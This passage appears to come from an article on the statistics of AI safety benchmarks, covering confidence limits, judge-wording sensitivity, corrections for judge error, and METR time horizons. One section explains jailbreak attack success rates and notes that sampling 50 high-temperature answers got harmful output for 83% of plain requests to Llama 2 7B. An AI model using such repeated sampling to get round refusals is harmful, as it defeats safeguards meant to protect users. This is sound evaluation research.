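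Showing that one model's failure rate is below a given limit takes far less data than ordering two models. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures on 299 requests. HarmBench is therefore large enough to provide evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, but far too small to order two models with rates near 1%.

These calculations assume independent requests. If a benchmark contains many variants of a few templates, the usual design effect applies and the true limits are higher. The limits also apply only to requests like those in the test. As Kaur points out, a clean result puts no limit on the rate in real use without a justified assumption about how test requests relate to real ones.

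### When a false "safe" costs more

Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, also measures how much a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares a worrying rate p with an acceptable rate of half that. A clean result on n requests multiplies the odds that the model has the worrying rate by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the effect depends heavily on the rate in question:

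| Worrying rate | Effect of no harmful answers on the odds | Effect of one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides them by 14 | Divides them by 7 |
| 0.1% | Divides them by 1.3 | Multiplies them by 1.5 |

If a harmful-answer rate of 1% would be worrying, then even one harmful answer in a test of about 500 is reassuring, because a 1% rate would produce about five. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, a test of that size would often find no harmful answers even at that rate, so a clean result is almost uninformative. The significance of the difference between zero and one harmful answer therefore depends on which rate would be worrying.

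The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how small Λ must be. Let L be the cost of releasing a model with the worrying rate, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost when the odds that the model has the worrying rate are at most 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, they are O × Λ after a clean result, so the evaluator needs

Λ ≤ 1/(L × O)

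With even starting odds and an L of 100, this takes 915 clean requests if the worrying rate is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. These numbers assume the acceptable rate is half the worrying one. If it were a tenth, 509 clean requests would be enough for a worrying rate of 1%.

### Ordering by upper limits

A cautious evaluator could order models by the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead of their measured rates. Suppose model S gives 2 harmful answers to 100 requests and model T gives 12 to 400. S has the lower measured rate, 2% against 3%. But the upper end of its exact 95% interval is 7.0%, against 5.2% for T, so T ranks first under the cautious rule.

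The test results do not settle which model is safer. A model with a true rate of 3% would give two or fewer harmful answers to 100 requests about 42% of the time. Whether caution is justified depends on how losses rise with the true rate. If every possible rate seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate is 2.9% for S and 3.2% for T, so S is the better choice for someone whose losses rise in proportion to the rate. But S has an 11% chance of a true rate above 5%, compared with less than 4% for T, so T is the better choice if a rate above 5% would be disastrous.

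Upper limits also penalise small tests. A model with no harmful answers in 60 requests has an upper limit of 6.0% and would rank below T. A wide interval can only worsen a model's rank here, the opposite of its effect under Arena's old rule. This gives developers a reason to test more, which is useful when they are responsible for showing that a model is safe. But the penalty is unfair to a small developer whose model someone else tested briefly, and it has little to do with which model is safer. A table ordered this way should show the number of requests beside each limit.

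If every model gets the same requests, the upper limits and the measured rates rank the models in the same order. With the number of requests fixed, each additional harmful answer raises both the measured rate and the upper limit.

### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

The calculations so far treat the count of harmful answers as correct. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the count depends on the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 HarmBench requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4-6, itself one of the six, judged all the answers under each of 12 sets of instructions.

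All 12 sets of instructions defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. In half of them, the judge had to break each answer into separate claims, and in the other half it had to give one overall assessment. Within each half, some sets gave the judge the role of a safety expert and others used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

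| Model | Lowest harmful-answer rate | Highest rate | Range (points) | Largest range from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The last column compares wordings with the same structure and kind of role, so most of the variation came from phrasing that Zhang intended to be equivalent. DeepSeek's 24.2-point range has a 95% interval of 20.4 to 28.7 points, so the choice of requests cannot explain it.

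The order changed much less than the rates. The average Kendall's tau between two wordings was 0.89, so on average less than one of the 15 pairs of models was ordered differently. DeepSeek had the highest rate under every wording.

Zhang then redrew the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted a pair as reversed if any two wordings put it in different orders within a redraw. The summary of results says that three of the 15 pairs reversed in more than half of the redraws, but the detailed table lists four:

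| Pair | Redraws with a reversal |
|---|---|
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 83.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 | 51.5% |

Only the unsafe end of the ranking is clearly stable, although Zhang describes both ends as stable. MiniMax had the lowest rate under 11 wordings but tied with GPT-4.1 at 4.2% under the other, so a slightly different set of requests could easily put GPT-4.1 first.

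These percentages exaggerate the effect of wording alone, because even one disagreement among 12 wordings counts and the redraws add noise. On the original requests, only two pairs changed order. Sonnet looked less safe than GLM-5 under two wordings and safer than Kimi under one.

In a second analysis, Zhang also varied the judge model. Average tau fell to 0.74, or about two pairs of models in different orders, and five pairs reversed in more than half of the redraws. The three judge models used differently worded instructions, so this result does not separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording.

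Copyright requests caused most of the movement. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their average harmful-answer rate varied by 39.6 points across wordings, while no other category's rate varied by more than 5.4 points. Reporting copyright separately would probably make the overall rates steadier. The rate for the chemical and biological category varied by only 4.3 points, but that is large compared with its average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the wordings give different results but not which wording is most accurate.

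### Which judge errors change the order

Suppose a judge flags a share t of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones. If a model's true rate is α, the expected share of flagged answers is

flagged rate = tα + f(1 − α) = f + (t − f)α

If t and f are the same for every model and t is larger than f, a higher true rate always gives a higher flagged rate. These shared errors don't change the expected order of the models, which may be why Zhang's rates changed so much more than the ranks did.

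Grading errors make the order of models harder to detect. If a grader flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, true harm rates of 2% and 4% become flagged rates of 6.5% and 8%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, and the noise grows because the number of false alarms also varies. An evaluator then needs about four times as many requests to detect the difference as with a grader that makes no errors. When harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. If the true harm rate is 0.5% and the same grader flags 2% of harmless answers instead of 5%, five of every six flagged answers are harmless.

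Even if a judge is equally accurate on two equally safe models, it can make one look less safe if its errors differ by model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge flags 46% of the first model's answers and 60% of the second's. This happens if it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second.

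Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. When harm is rare, almost all of the difference in false-alarm rates between two models appears in their flagged rates, so a 2-point difference in false alarms can outweigh a 1-point difference in harm.

### Correcting rates for judge error

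An evaluator who knows t and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − f)/(t − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. They estimate the two error rates from answers that people have also labelled, and their interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates:

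variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + α² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here r is the flagged rate among n test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful answers.

In the earlier example, a flagged rate of 6.5% gives a corrected rate of (6.5 − 5)/0.75, or 2%. With 400 test answers and 200 labelled answers of each kind, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 7%. Most of the variance comes from the estimate of f, so labelling 2,000 harmless answers would lower the upper end to about 5.5%, while labelling more harmful ones would barely change it. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot to decide how many answers of each kind to label.

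Correcting every model's rate with the same t and f cannot change the order, because the correction subtracts the same number from each rate and divides the results by the same number. If errors that differ between models have distorted the order, only corrections based on separate labels for each model can fix it.

A shared correction can even make a wrong order look more certain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on a capability benchmark, the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers:

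| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Separate prediction-powered corrections | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction enlarged a misleading gap by dividing it by a small number. The prediction-powered method combines judge marks with a small human sample, as Chatzi and colleagues do for votes. It got the direction of the gap right, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

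Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each model, and how much it differs between models, before applying any correction. A large difference rules out a shared correction, but a small one doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a significant lead.

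### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Some answers fit neither label, such as nonsense or an irrelevant reply that doesn't refuse. HELM Safety, a Stanford framework for comparing models on several safety benchmarks, scores a safe answer 1, a harmful one 0 and an intermediate one 0.5, then averages the scores. In an August 2026 study of small models, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo tested how much the 0.5 matters. The tool-use study described earlier has the same title but is unrelated.

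Researchers tested 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters and ranked them in six ways, scoring ambiguous answers as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out. The order changed substantially on AirBench, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench but hardly at all on Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe requests.

For a subset of 16 models, the average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.4 places on HarmBench and 0.75 on Simple Safety Tests, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o labelled 55% of the HarmBench answers ambiguous, compared with 6% on Simple Safety Tests. With a Llama model as the judge, the average gap was 4.5 places on HarmBench and 1.2 on Simple Safety Tests.

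Two models from the HarmBench results show how a reversal happens:

| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Score if ambiguous = 0 | = 0.5 | = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 26% | 73% | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Gemma ranks above Qwen if an ambiguous answer is scored higher than about 0.25, and below it if the value is lower. Gemma is the better choice for someone worried about harmful instructions, because 1% of its answers were harmful, compared with 13% of Qwen's. Someone who needs clear refusals might prefer Qwen, and the average score doesn't show this trade-off.

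Shaik, Li and Luo suggest multiplying each model's average by its share of unambiguous answers, and using the product as a warning sign rather than a measure of safety. Ranking models by this product could be dangerous. On HarmBench, it would lift Danube2 1.8B from last place to twelfth, although 51% of that model's answers were harmful, the highest share of all 26 models. Showing the three shares separately avoids this problem.

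The stable order on Simple Safety Tests isn't necessarily accurate either. The test has only 100 requests, so the standard error of a model's score can be as large as 5 points. The two judges also gave opposite labels, one safe and the other harmful, to 11% of the answers on Simple Safety Tests, compared with 4% on HarmBench. The SALAD-Bench result depends partly on the researchers' own method of converting that benchmark's probabilities into three labels. Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers on AirBench, so the treatment of these answers should matter less for them.

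### When attack success rates are comparable

Many safety tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and report the attack success rate. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, these rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid.

One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for another. The first figure came from generating 392 answers to each request and picking the one most likely to count as harmful, while the second came from a single answer per request. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

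1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that repetition alone can be effective. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

Changing the number of attempts per request can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose model V has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives any request, while model W always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, V looks safer, at 2% against 10%. With 50 attempts, V gives at least one harmful answer to about 64% of requests, while W's rate stays at 10%. One attempt is the right measure for a user who asks once, while many attempts are the right measure for a determined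 attacker. A table that mixes the two measures has no clear meaning, even if its confidence intervals are narrow.

The requests can also be invalid. In a set meant to test violations of providers' policies, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of ten requests in the political category to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven to be borderline and two to be acceptable. A model that answered the acceptable requests would look less safe than one that refused them.

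### What an official safety result reported

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur calculates an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for this failure rate. Even if a later model had no failures on the same prompts, the difference would not be statistically significant, because the two models would differ on only four prompts (p = 0.125).

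The card also reports that Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card counts failures by prompt, so readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users would experience. Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from frontier developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total. None of the disclosures reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated. Without these numbers, nobody can build rank intervals from the disclosures.

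### METR's time horizons

Some safety decisions depend on what a model can do rather than on how often it complies with harmful requests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability with a 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

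The intervals are wide and skewed:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |

The first row comes from a January note by METR (2026), and the second from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the best models were close to solving all of it. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but not how long. The interval for Opus 4.6 therefore extends about 7 hours below the estimate and 54 hours above it, too uneven for a single "plus or minus" figure.

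The two intervals overlap between 5.3 and 20.4 hours. However, METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A paired bootstrap of the tasks could test how well the data support the models' order.

Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to the same analysis. If the error multiplied every task's time by the same factor, the models' order would not change, much as with shared judge errors.

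Differences between models' time horizons are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The figures in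 the table predate that change.

### Fixed thresholds and rankings

A release decision usually depends on whether a model is safe enough, but a ranking shows only how safe it is relative to other models. All the models in a ranking could be too dangerous to release, or all could be acceptable. Evaluators can instead compare each model with a fixed limit, so that adding another model to the table does not change the results for the rest.

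Suppose a developer will release a model only if the 95% upper limit on its harmful-answer rate is below 1%. A model tested on 400 requests passes only if it gives no harmful answers. The model with 0 harmful answers therefore passes and the model with 2 fails, although the data do not establish which has the lower rate. This is consistent, because failing means only that the developer has not shown the rate to be below 1%.

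A small test makes this rule very strict. With 400 requests, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 13% of the time. With 2,000 requests, it could give up to 12 harmful answers and still pass, and it would pass about 79% of the time. The larger test therefore causes fewer unnecessary delays, while a model with a true rate of 1% or more still has at most a 5% chance of passing either test.

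The same reasoning applies to capabilities. If a policy required extra safeguards for any model whose time horizon might exceed 16 hours, Opus 4.5 would need them under the January estimate, because its interval reached 20 hours even though its estimated horizon was under 5.

Judge errors that affect all models similarly distort threshold results more than rankings. In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful-answer rate under all 12 wordings, but its measured rate would meet a 20% limit under three of them and fail under nine. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, even a model that gives no harmful answers will almost certainly fail a 1% limit on a large test unless the evaluator corrects for the error. An evaluator who uses a threshold should choose the judge and its instructions in advance and check the judge's decisions against human labels.

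A comparison is more useful when a developer wants to replace a model already in use. The developer then needs to know whether the new version is less safe than the old one, and judge errors that affect both versions equally matter less. The developer must choose an indifference margin, here the largest acceptable increase in the harmful-answer rate, and show that the upper end of the interval for the difference is below it. If both versions have a true rate of 1% and are tested on separate requests, an 80% chance of ruling out a 0.5-percentage-point increase takes about 4,900 requests per version.

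A ranking is also useful to a buyer choosing among models that have all met a threshold. If the remaining differences are too small to detect, the buyer can choose by cost or capability instead. But if a developer tests many versions and releases whichever one passes, the threshold's stated error rate no longer holds unless that version also passes on new requests.
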